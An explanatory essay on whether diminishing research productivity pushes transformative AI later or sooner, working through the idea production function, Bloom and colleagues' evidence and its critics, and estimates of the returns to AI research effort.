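# Does falling progress per AI researcher mean transformative AI will come sooner or later?

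## What does "less progress per researcher" mean, and sooner or later than what?

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that produced it. In many fields it has fallen for decades, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The same concern applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where progress depends on researchers finding better ways to design and train systems. It therefore affects forecasts of when AI will be capable enough to transform the economy and society.

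Many people who accept that progress per researcher is falling still expect very capable AI soon, although at first sight the decline should make the remaining advances take longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. The paper lists diminishing returns first among the forces that could hold AI progress back. It also reports tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems would carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and argues that even full automation of AI research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

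These positions are compatible. "Later" is meaningful only relative to a specific forecast, and the researchers whose productivity is falling may include AI systems.

### The terms

Research effort is the combined input to research. In studies of the wider economy, it usually means people. Bloom and colleagues measure it as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wages of highly educated workers. In AI, effort also includes AI systems that do research and the computing power that researchers spend on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. The choice of measure can change the result, because a laboratory that triples its experiments without hiring anyone may see more progress per researcher but less per unit of total effort.

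Progress here means percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. By this definition, a team that adds the same absolute amount to a technology every year has falling research productivity, because each addition is a smaller percentage of a growing total.

The usual measure of progress in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. Efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of reaching the training performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. But AI also becomes more capable because developers buy more and better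 chips. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines algorithms and chips into a single measure, "effective compute." Slower algorithmic progress therefore need not slow AI by the same proportion, at least while spending on chips continues.

The date in dispute may be that of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though forecasters set the bar in different places, which sometimes changes the predicted date greatly. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called AI Futures Project, comes with a discussion of a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Transformative AI is AI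 whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects, the two could arrive at different dates if, for instance, a highly capable system spread slowly through the economy.

### The idea production function

Most of the debate rests on a model that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed for whole economies. Earlier growth models implied that more research would bring permanently faster growth, and Jones argued that the records of industrialized countries contradicted them. His alternative, in the form that Epoch AI applies to software, is the idea production function:

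(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and E is research effort. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The constant θ only sets the scale, while the two exponents determine how the growth rate changes with A and E.

The exponent β describes how quickly percentage improvements get harder as the technology advances. At β = 0 they get no harder, while at β = 1 each doubling of the technology halves the growth that a fixed effort can produce. At β = 0.5, each doubling cuts that growth by about 29 percent. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a value between 0 and 1 is consistent with past discoveries helping researchers. In that range, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as knowledge accumulates, but less as a percentage. When β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

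The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more research goes on at once. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ = 0.5. Jones attributes values below 1 to duplication, since several teams may find the same thing. Chan and colleagues add that some valuable research is hard to do in parallel.

The phrase "less progress per researcher" is ambiguous because either exponent can lower the progress that each researcher yields. If a laboratory doubles its staff and gets only 41 percent more growth, output per researcher drops by 29 percent, even if good ideas are as plentiful as before. Shrinking the laboratory again would undo this crowding but not the effect of β, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Knowing only the number of researchers and the growth rate at one moment is not enough to distinguish the two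 effects.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When r is high, extra effort produces a lot of progress before the rising difficulty of finding ideas cancels its effect. Two simple examples, both with β and λ set to 1, show what r determines.

In the first case, effort is constant. A team of fixed size starts by improving a technology at 10 percent a year. Since β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, a tenth of the starting level. After 10 years the technology has doubled and is growing at 5 percent a year. It doubles again by year 30, when growth is down to 2.5 percent, and a third time only by year 70. The team never runs out of improvements to make, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

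Now let effort grow by 10 percent a year from the same starting point. The growth rate of the technology holds steady if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so that the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty. This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of the technology. Dividing by β gives the result:

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of effort

With r = 1, the technology improves by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, for as long as effort keeps growing at that pace. By year 30 it reaches 20 times its starting level, against four times for the fixed team. If growth has been steady, economists can also use this relation to estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by that of the effort behind it.

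Research productivity falls in both cases, but further in the one with steady progress. By year 30, the fixed team is a quarter as productive per unit of effort as it was at the start. The expanding research force is a twentieth as productive, because it has already made many more of the available improvements. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have dropped so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much. A steep fall in productivity can therefore accompany rapid progress, and does not by itself show that a field is slowing down. In Bloom and colleagues' accounting, growth is research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so growth can stay constant if the number of researchers rises as productivity falls.

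The function doesn't specify where the growth in effort comes from. The number of human researchers grows at a pace that depends on population, education and budgets. The number of AI researchers would grow partly because the technology itself had improved. In Epoch AI's simple version of the model, under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

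### Three baselines

Suppose that transformative AI requires a twentyfold improvement in some technology and that, as in the second case above, β and λ are 1 and effort grows by 10 percent a year. The improvement then arrives in year 30. Whether that counts as late depends on the forecaster's method. The dates below come from this toy model and are not predictions of when transformative AI will arrive.

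| Forecasting method | Forecast | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the past growth rate of 10 percent | Year 30 | Effort keeps growing as before: year 30 | No change |
| Assume constant progress per researcher | Year 14 | Ideas get harder to find: year 30 | Later |
| Count human research only | Year 30 | AI systems double total effort from year 10: year 24 | Sooner |

A forecaster who extends a past trend has usually already accounted for falling progress per researcher. If ideas were getting harder to find throughout the period the trend covers, its slope reflects that, and subtracting more for diminishing returns would count the decline twice. The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. It tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured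 by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's simple extrapolation, the time horizon grows exponentially with calendar time.

Such a forecast depends on the unstated assumption that effort will keep growing as it did. AI Futures Project notes that METR's method makes no allowance for slower growth in computing power or labor, and sees a significant chance of a slowdown as developers meet limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In the toy model, if effort stopped growing in year 10, the twentyfold improvement would arrive in year 74 instead of year 30. Research productivity would decline no more steeply than the forecaster had implicitly assumed, but growing effort would no longer offset the decline.

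Falling progress per researcher does mean "later" than forecast if the forecaster assumed it would stay constant. Bloom and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of papers on economic growth in the preceding decade made this assumption. Because effort in the example is rising, constant progress per researcher implies an ever higher growth rate, and the forecast comes out 16 years too early.

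AI Futures Project unknowingly made a version of this assumption in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The model implied that if AI systems doubled the pace of software research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The group has since found and removed the assumption. That correction, together with a lower estimate of how much early AI systems help researchers, delayed its forecast date for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers by about two years. We can't tell from this figure how much of the delay is due to diminishing returns alone.

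Finally, a forecast may leave out the research that AI systems themselves will do. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for expected algorithmic progress, and gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Later models in the same tradition, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, added the automation of AI research while keeping diminishing returns. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. The ten-year gap doesn't isolate the effect of automation, since the models differ in other ways and forecast different milestones, but including automation fairly clearly makes the forecast earlier.

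In the toy model, AI systems double total research effort in year 10. The technology's growth rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent, then drifts back toward 10 as the easier discoveries run out. The target still arrives about six years early, compared with ten if the extra effort had doubled growth permanently, as in the *AI 2027* model. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the gain from the added researchers without reversing it, and AI comes "sooner" only relative to a forecast that left those researchers out.

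Forecasts rarely fit a single row of the table. METR's extrapolation includes the effect of past diminishing returns but, according to AI Futures Project, omits any future speedup from AI research, so its forecast could be too early or too late.

### Arrival and effects

The difficulty of finding ideas bears on both when AGI or transformative AI arrives and how much, and how quickly, things change after that.

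Writers haven't settled on terms for the second question. Cunningham (2026) collects several decades of competing terms in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, most of them used only by the people who coined them. Some describe the AI systems, such as Holden Karnofsky's "PASTA," which is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Others describe the economy. Davidson defined "explosive growth" in 2021 as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, while the economist William Nordhaus set the threshold for an economic "singularity" at 20 percent.

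Researchers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. They also warn that in such an acceleration, AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at the broader work that economic growth depends on. An early date for automated AI research would then be a poor guide to how soon, or how much, the rest of the economy would change.

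## Is each researcher producing less across science and technology?

Most of the evidence that progress per researcher is falling comes from outside AI, and much of the argument concerns one paper, Bloom and colleagues' study of American research since the 1930s. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper; the *American Economic Review* published the final article in 2020. Few critics deny that research spending has grown much faster than its measured results, but they disagree about whether economists measure those results properly and whether a shortage of ideas explains the gap.

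### How Bloom and colleagues measured the decline

For each field, the authors needed a growth rate and a measure of research effort. In most cases they calculated effort by dividing research spending, including money for equipment, by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This allows for differences in talent, because if a field has already hired its best candidates and takes on weaker ones at lower salaries, the new hires add less to the total. Growth per dollar would be a misleading measure because pay rises as an economy grows, which would lower the result even if a fixed number of researchers could keep growth constant forever.

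For the economy as a whole, the authors used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that decline reflects the extra effort, because TFP growth fell by less than half. Research productivity fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year, halving every 13 years. The United States would therefore have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

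The best-known case is computer chips. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment manufacturers. Research effort rose 18-fold, so with growth held constant, research productivity fell 18-fold. The fall is 8-fold if each company's spending counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition of chip research. Missing data on early research would exaggerate the decline, so they included companies that are less well known today, such as Fairchild; Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the 1971 total.

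In agriculture, the authors compared the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on research to improve them. They made two estimates for each crop, and research productivity fell in seven of the eight. In the other, for cotton, it rose by 1.3 percent a year. A review by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, cites other evidence that technological progress in American agriculture has slowed, and that pests and a changing climate don't easily explain the slowdown.

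The results are less regular for medicine, where the paper measures output in years of life saved and effort in scientific publications or clinical trials. For heart disease, years of life saved fell by a factor of 5 per publication and 25 per trial between 1968 and 2011. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then declined. The gain per cancer trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Per publication, however, research productivity across all cancers fell by a factor of only 1.2 over three decades. The paper suggests that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder.

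These fields might be unrepresentative, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines publicly traded companies, using growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per employee as substitutes for a count of new ideas. Among 469 companies with three decades of data, research effort nearly quadrupled and research productivity, measured by sales, fell by a factor of 9. It rose at only about 12 percent of them. These data are weaker than the case studies, since sales change for many reasons besides research, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank. Counting those decades as 1 percent growth still gives an 8-fold fall.

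From these figures they estimate β, the exponent for diminishing returns. They assume that λ is 1, so β is the annual decline in research productivity divided by the annual growth of the technology.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7.2, 4.5 |
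| Soybeans (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −7.3%, −4.4% | 6.3, 3.8 |
| Cotton (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 2.5, −0.9 |
| Wheat (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −6.1%, −3.3% | 6.8, 3.7 |
| Public companies (four measures) | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Medicine is missing because the authors measured its results in years of life, not as a growth rate.

Chips have a very low β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's, because they improved so much faster. Research productivity in chips fell 7 percent a year while chips improved 35 percent a year, whereas in the whole economy it fell about 5 percent a year while TFP grew only about 1.5 percent. If λ is 1, the returns to research effort, r, equal 1/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. This difference greatly affects how much AI researchers could speed up growth.

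The β values aren't strictly comparable, however, because they depend on the unit of progress. If a chip needs four times as many transistors to be twice as useful, its usefulness grows half as fast as its density, and β is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The choice of λ has less effect on the overall pattern. When Bloom and colleagues lowered λ to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, research productivity in the economy still halved every 17 years, although the small decline per cancer publication became a small rise.

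### Does the result depend on what counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that whether research productivity fell depends on how an idea is defined. If an idea is something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. The transistor counts are consistent with both definitions. Equitable Growth, in its *Should-Read* note on Bloom et al.'s paper, similarly asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

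Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of progress changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues count absolute gains in life expectancy because it has tended to rise linearly, but they count percentage gains in crop yields, which also grew roughly linearly. If economists pick whichever definition makes past progress look steady, research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however quickly the field advances.

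This objection is much stronger for chips than for the other cases. With a β of 0.2, chip researchers each added more transistors over time even as their percentage contribution shrank. But if crop yields rise by the same amount every year while research effort expands, each researcher adds less in both absolute and percentage terms. The same is true of the economy, where TFP growing at 1.5 percent a year roughly tripled over the period, so a 41-fold fall in percentage terms is still a more than tenfold fall in absolute terms. In medicine, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 when measured by percentage gains. They get a 1.2-fold rise by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. Percentage growth is also the appropriate measure for judging whether an exponential trend can continue.

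Their other main criticism is that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues accept that some TFP growth may come from sources other than new ideas, such as resources moving to better uses. But if research productivity had stayed constant, growth from innovation would have increased 23-fold since the 1930s. Measured TFP growth declined over that period, so the measurement error would have to be enormous.

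Progress can also move to new fields. An economist studying vacuum tubes might have found sharply diminishing returns and missed the arrival of the transistor. In an interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, Nicholas Bloom says that individual areas will obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to compensate. The economy-wide figures are better evidence on this point than the case studies, since they include growth from new products. Bloom and colleagues concede that all the additional research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as productively as ever. They think this is unlikely, because they know of no growth model that predicts it when the population is growing. The decline also doesn't seem to be limited to the United States. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by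 Böing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to China and Germany.

### Ideas or growth?

Two more recent studies of American companies accept that growth has been disappointing but reject the explanation. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses detailed confidential data from the US Census Bureau to study manufacturing between 1976 and 2018.

Ando and colleagues found that a given percentage increase in a company's research now raises its productivity by more than it used to, and that the return on an additional dollar of research has also risen sharply. They explain that competitors' research has become more effective too, so innovations become obsolete sooner. A company may therefore gain more from each innovation but benefit from it for less time, which would explain why growth is slow even though research has become more effective.

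A company's returns from research can rise while research productivity falls across the economy. If two competitors each spend heavily to replace the other's product, both budgets count as research effort, but the economy gains only the improvement of one product over the other. Sustaining growth would still take more and more research, but the cause would be competition, and new ideas might be no harder to find than before.

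*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses patents to measure ideas across all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and firms with faster growth in patenting still tend to have faster growth in labor productivity. On this evidence, companies have not become worse at producing patentable ideas.

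A patent may not represent the same amount of progress from one decade to the next. Earlier economists drew the opposite lesson from patents. Bloom and colleagues cite Zvi Griliches's 1994 summary of research on the decline in patents per dollar of research spending. Academic science has a similar measurement problem. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) compare several measures of research productivity and find that publications per researcher have risen sharply, while measures of novelty and breakthroughs show no comparable gains. The case that percentage growth requires ever more research is therefore considerably stronger than the case that ideas, however counted, are running short.

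### If ideas get harder to find, why did growth accelerate?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense. But in *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, he points out that if nothing else mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Instead, growth accelerated over most of history. Crawford thinks this happened because research inputs became larger and more efficient, so people's ability to find ideas generally improved faster than the difficulty rose. He considers the slower growth of the past 50 years an aberration that the balance between these forces only partly explains, and he sees no reason for the long-term pattern to change.

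His history is consistent with the idea production function, but the condition for accelerating growth is demanding. Research effort has to grow at an increasing rate, unless r rises. With a β of 3.4 for the US economy and the historical 4.3 percent annual growth in research effort, the steady-growth formula gives TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year. Doubling that rate would require effort to grow by 8.6 percent a year, which means doubling the research workforce roughly every eight years instead of every sixteen.

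Bloom and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that slower growth in research inputs contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early 21st century. Past acceleration is therefore a reason for optimism only if something keeps increasing the growth of research effort. Human researchers alone would struggle to do that indefinitely, which is one reason the prospect of AI researchers matters.

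### Which obstacles would AI researchers share?

The usual explanation for the decline is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. This applies to human and AI researchers alike, because it depends on the technology and what people have already discovered. A large group of AI systems designing chips would also use up the easier improvements, probably faster. The decline in chip research productivity fits this explanation fairly well. The early rise in cancer research productivity fits less well, unless new methods or discoveries temporarily made further advances easier.

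A second explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. It comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who proposed the idea production function). His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) documented that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022), a survey of the controversy, explains that Benjamin Jones's model predicts poor long-run growth if this burden is an inevitable result of progress.

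AI researchers would avoid much of this burden. Every human scientist has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it. Training on a growing body of knowledge would still take resources, but they would be spread across many copies. Castellacci and colleagues suggest that AI could also make existing knowledge easier to search and allow smaller teams to do work that used to require large collaborations. If the burden of knowledge accounts for part of the historical decline, then a β estimated from human research overstates the difficulty that AI researchers would face. Bloom and colleagues' estimates don't separate the burden of knowledge from the depletion of easy ideas, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

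Other writers blame institutions. Shkliarevsky's survey lists academic hierarchies, the politicization of research and a lack of real competition between ideas among many suggested causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have made other research less productive. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating faster. Inherent diminishing returns are only one possible explanation. Still, problems specific to universities can't easily account for an 18-fold decline in an industry where companies did much of the research.

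AI systems would still work for organizations with poor incentives, even though they don't compete for tenure or slow down after becoming professors. A company could use them for defensive research, as it already uses people. There are some early signs of a similar problem among human scientists who use AI. Hao and colleagues, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, analyzed 41.3 million papers. They found that researchers who used AI in their work published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.6 percent reduction in the range of topics studied, as work moved toward areas with plenty of data. The threefold difference isn't necessarily due to AI, because more productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it.

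AI researchers might also duplicate each other's work more than people do. Castellacci and colleagues report a study by Song and colleagues that found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that leading models from four providers made in chemistry and physics. A thousand AI researchers with the same blind spots could explore fewer distinct ideas than a thousand people. That would lower λ, so adding more of them would speed up research less than proportionally, even if each one could master a field without years of education.

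## Is it happening inside AI research?

Research productivity in AI has almost certainly fallen. Staff at the leading laboratories have multiplied every year since late 2022, while algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly but at a roughly steady rate. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, research productivity falls about 16-fold in three years, nearly as much as research productivity in computer chips fell over four decades.

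AI research may still have good returns. Most estimates of r for AI are close to 1 or above it, compared with about 0.3 for the US economy. But the estimates are very uncertain and depend heavily on whether economists count only researchers or also the computing power that researchers use.

### How fast is research effort growing?

Public data rarely separate researchers from other employees, so most estimates use total staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth at frontier laboratories between 2023 and 2025, and similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Tadepalli (2026) settles on about 2.4-fold in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. These totals include sales staff and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown faster or slower than total staff.

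The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Research uses only some of this capacity, but still a large amount. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10 percent for final training runs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate from OpenAI's spending that its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, faster than the world's.

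AI systems that do research are the third input and the least documented. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on this input, and they assume it was still small compared with salaries and experiments. The estimates of r below therefore mostly describe research by people, and total effort has probably grown faster since.

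### How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It found no clear slowdown after the transformer, the design behind most current language models, appeared in 2017.

Later estimates are often higher. Anson Ho, the lead author of that study, reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His list includes three studies from 2025 (Scher; Ho, Denain and colleagues; and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker). He also discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their own training experiments instead of analyzing published models. Most of this work concerns pre-training,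 the initial training of a model on a large body of text, and captures little of the post-training that follows.

| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model and trend lines | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
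| Scher | Trend lines | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to large models | 2.2-fold | Not given |
| Ho, all training | Personal judgment | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Some are 95 percent intervals, Ho's own is an 80 percent interval, and Scher's goes with an overall guess of 20-fold a year.

To draw a trend line, researchers choose a level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Few models qualify at any one level, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. For one of his, Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally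 good algorithms and data at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods give rates in that range and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. But benchmark gains may overstate gains on other work, since developers can train models to do well on the tests.

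Research productivity fell whichever of these figures is right. A threefold yearly gain is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and a tenfold gain is ln 10, or 2.30. Even if progress had sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, the growth rate would only have doubled, and a workforce growing 2.5-fold a year would offset that doubling in less than a year. The value of r depends much more on which figure is used.

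### How can productivity fall while r is above 1?

Suppose that the number of researchers doubles every year while algorithmic efficiency triples. The growth rate of efficiency stays at ln 3, but twice as many people produce it each year, so progress per researcher halves annually. After five years it is down to a thirty-second of its starting level. The returns to research effort are nevertheless high:

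r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6

Here each doubling of staff comes with a tripling of efficiency. If efficiency instead grew by a steady 10 percent a year, productivity would halve just as fast, but r would be only about 0.14.

In absolute terms, the researchers in the example become more productive. Total improvements triple each year while the workforce doubles, so each person adds 50 percent more efficiency than the year before. If λ is 1, β is about 0.63 in this example.

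The result changes when compute counts as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, which assumes that a lab budgets sensibly and so gets as much from the last dollar it spends on salaries as from the last dollar it spends on chips. Under that assumption, if all inputs grow by the same small percentage, an input that takes two thirds of the budget contributes two thirds of the effect.

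A 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, the growth rate of total effort is:

1/3 × ln 2.5 + 2/3 × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

Efficiency that triples each year also has a growth rate of 1.10, so r is about 1.0. Cunningham and colleagues get the same value with slightly rounder numbers, assuming that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple. Faster hiring explains part of the drop from 1.6, since 2.5-fold staff growth would give an r of 1.2 without counting compute. The table repeats the calculation for three rates of efficiency growth.

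| Efficiency gain per year | r, staff doubling | r, staff growing 2.5-fold | r, staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Fully automated research would speed itself up if r were above 1. With a threefold gain, r is either clearly above 1 or right at 1, depending on the choice of inputs. With a tenfold gain, r is above 1 in every column.

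Even when r is estimated with compute included, it overstates what extra labor alone would achieve, because it measures the return to growing staff and compute together. With the same weights, doubling both inputs doubles effort, but doubling only the staff multiplies it by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. If r is 1, the return to labor alone is therefore about a third, and doubling the staff eventually makes algorithmic efficiency 26 percent higher than it would have been, instead of twice as high.

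Leaving compute out of the calculation doesn't solve this problem, because the staff-only figure of 1.6 includes all the progress that researchers made with the help of growing compute. If staff doubled each year while compute grew 3.3-fold, r for the two together would be about 1.1, and the return to labor alone would be just under 0.4. All of this assumes that laboratories can replace chips with people to a moderate degree. If they couldn't, extra labor would achieve even less.

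### What have researchers estimated?

Epoch AI's earlier work, which accompanied a 2024 paper, looked at several kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each accepted change improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r was probably below 1, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

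Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically distinguishable from 1. For each field, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, which amounts to one data point, and it gave more weight to chess.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill used the same approach for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of research publications. Chan and colleagues instead describe the measure as the number of unique authors, which Epoch AI had used before. For progress, Ho and Whitfill again had only an average growth rate in each field. They started with a broad range of plausible parameter values and used Bayesian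 inference to find which fitted the data.

Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and the only one whose 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38, which would mean severely diminishing returns, to 2.71. An r above 1 is therefore plausible but not established.

The separate values of λ and β are less believable than their ratio. Chan and colleagues report that λ averages 1.40 across the three fields. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would raise the growth rate 2.6-fold, so each researcher would become more productive as more joined. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data. They hope the ratio is still informative, and it may be, because many combinations of λ and β fit a single growth rate about equally well.

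They also tried a second measure of effort for language models, combining staff and compute at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85, compute at 1.3 and efficiency at 1.1. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate based on papers. Because both inputs grew quickly, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 if compute's share is anywhere from 59 to 75 percent, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider. The return to labor alone varies much more, falling from 0.40 to 0.23 as compute's share rises.

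The most recent estimate, by Tadepalli, is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It counts only staff as research effort. It measures progress mainly by inference efficiency, which is how much useful work a trained model can do with a given amount of compute. Inference efficiency is a better guide to how many AI researchers a laboratory could run than training efficiency, which earlier estimates used. But there is little direct evidence on inference efficiency, so Tadepalli combines one estimate of it with three of training efficiency and arrives at a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

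| Estimate | Field | Research effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | Not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and compute | About 1 | Not given |
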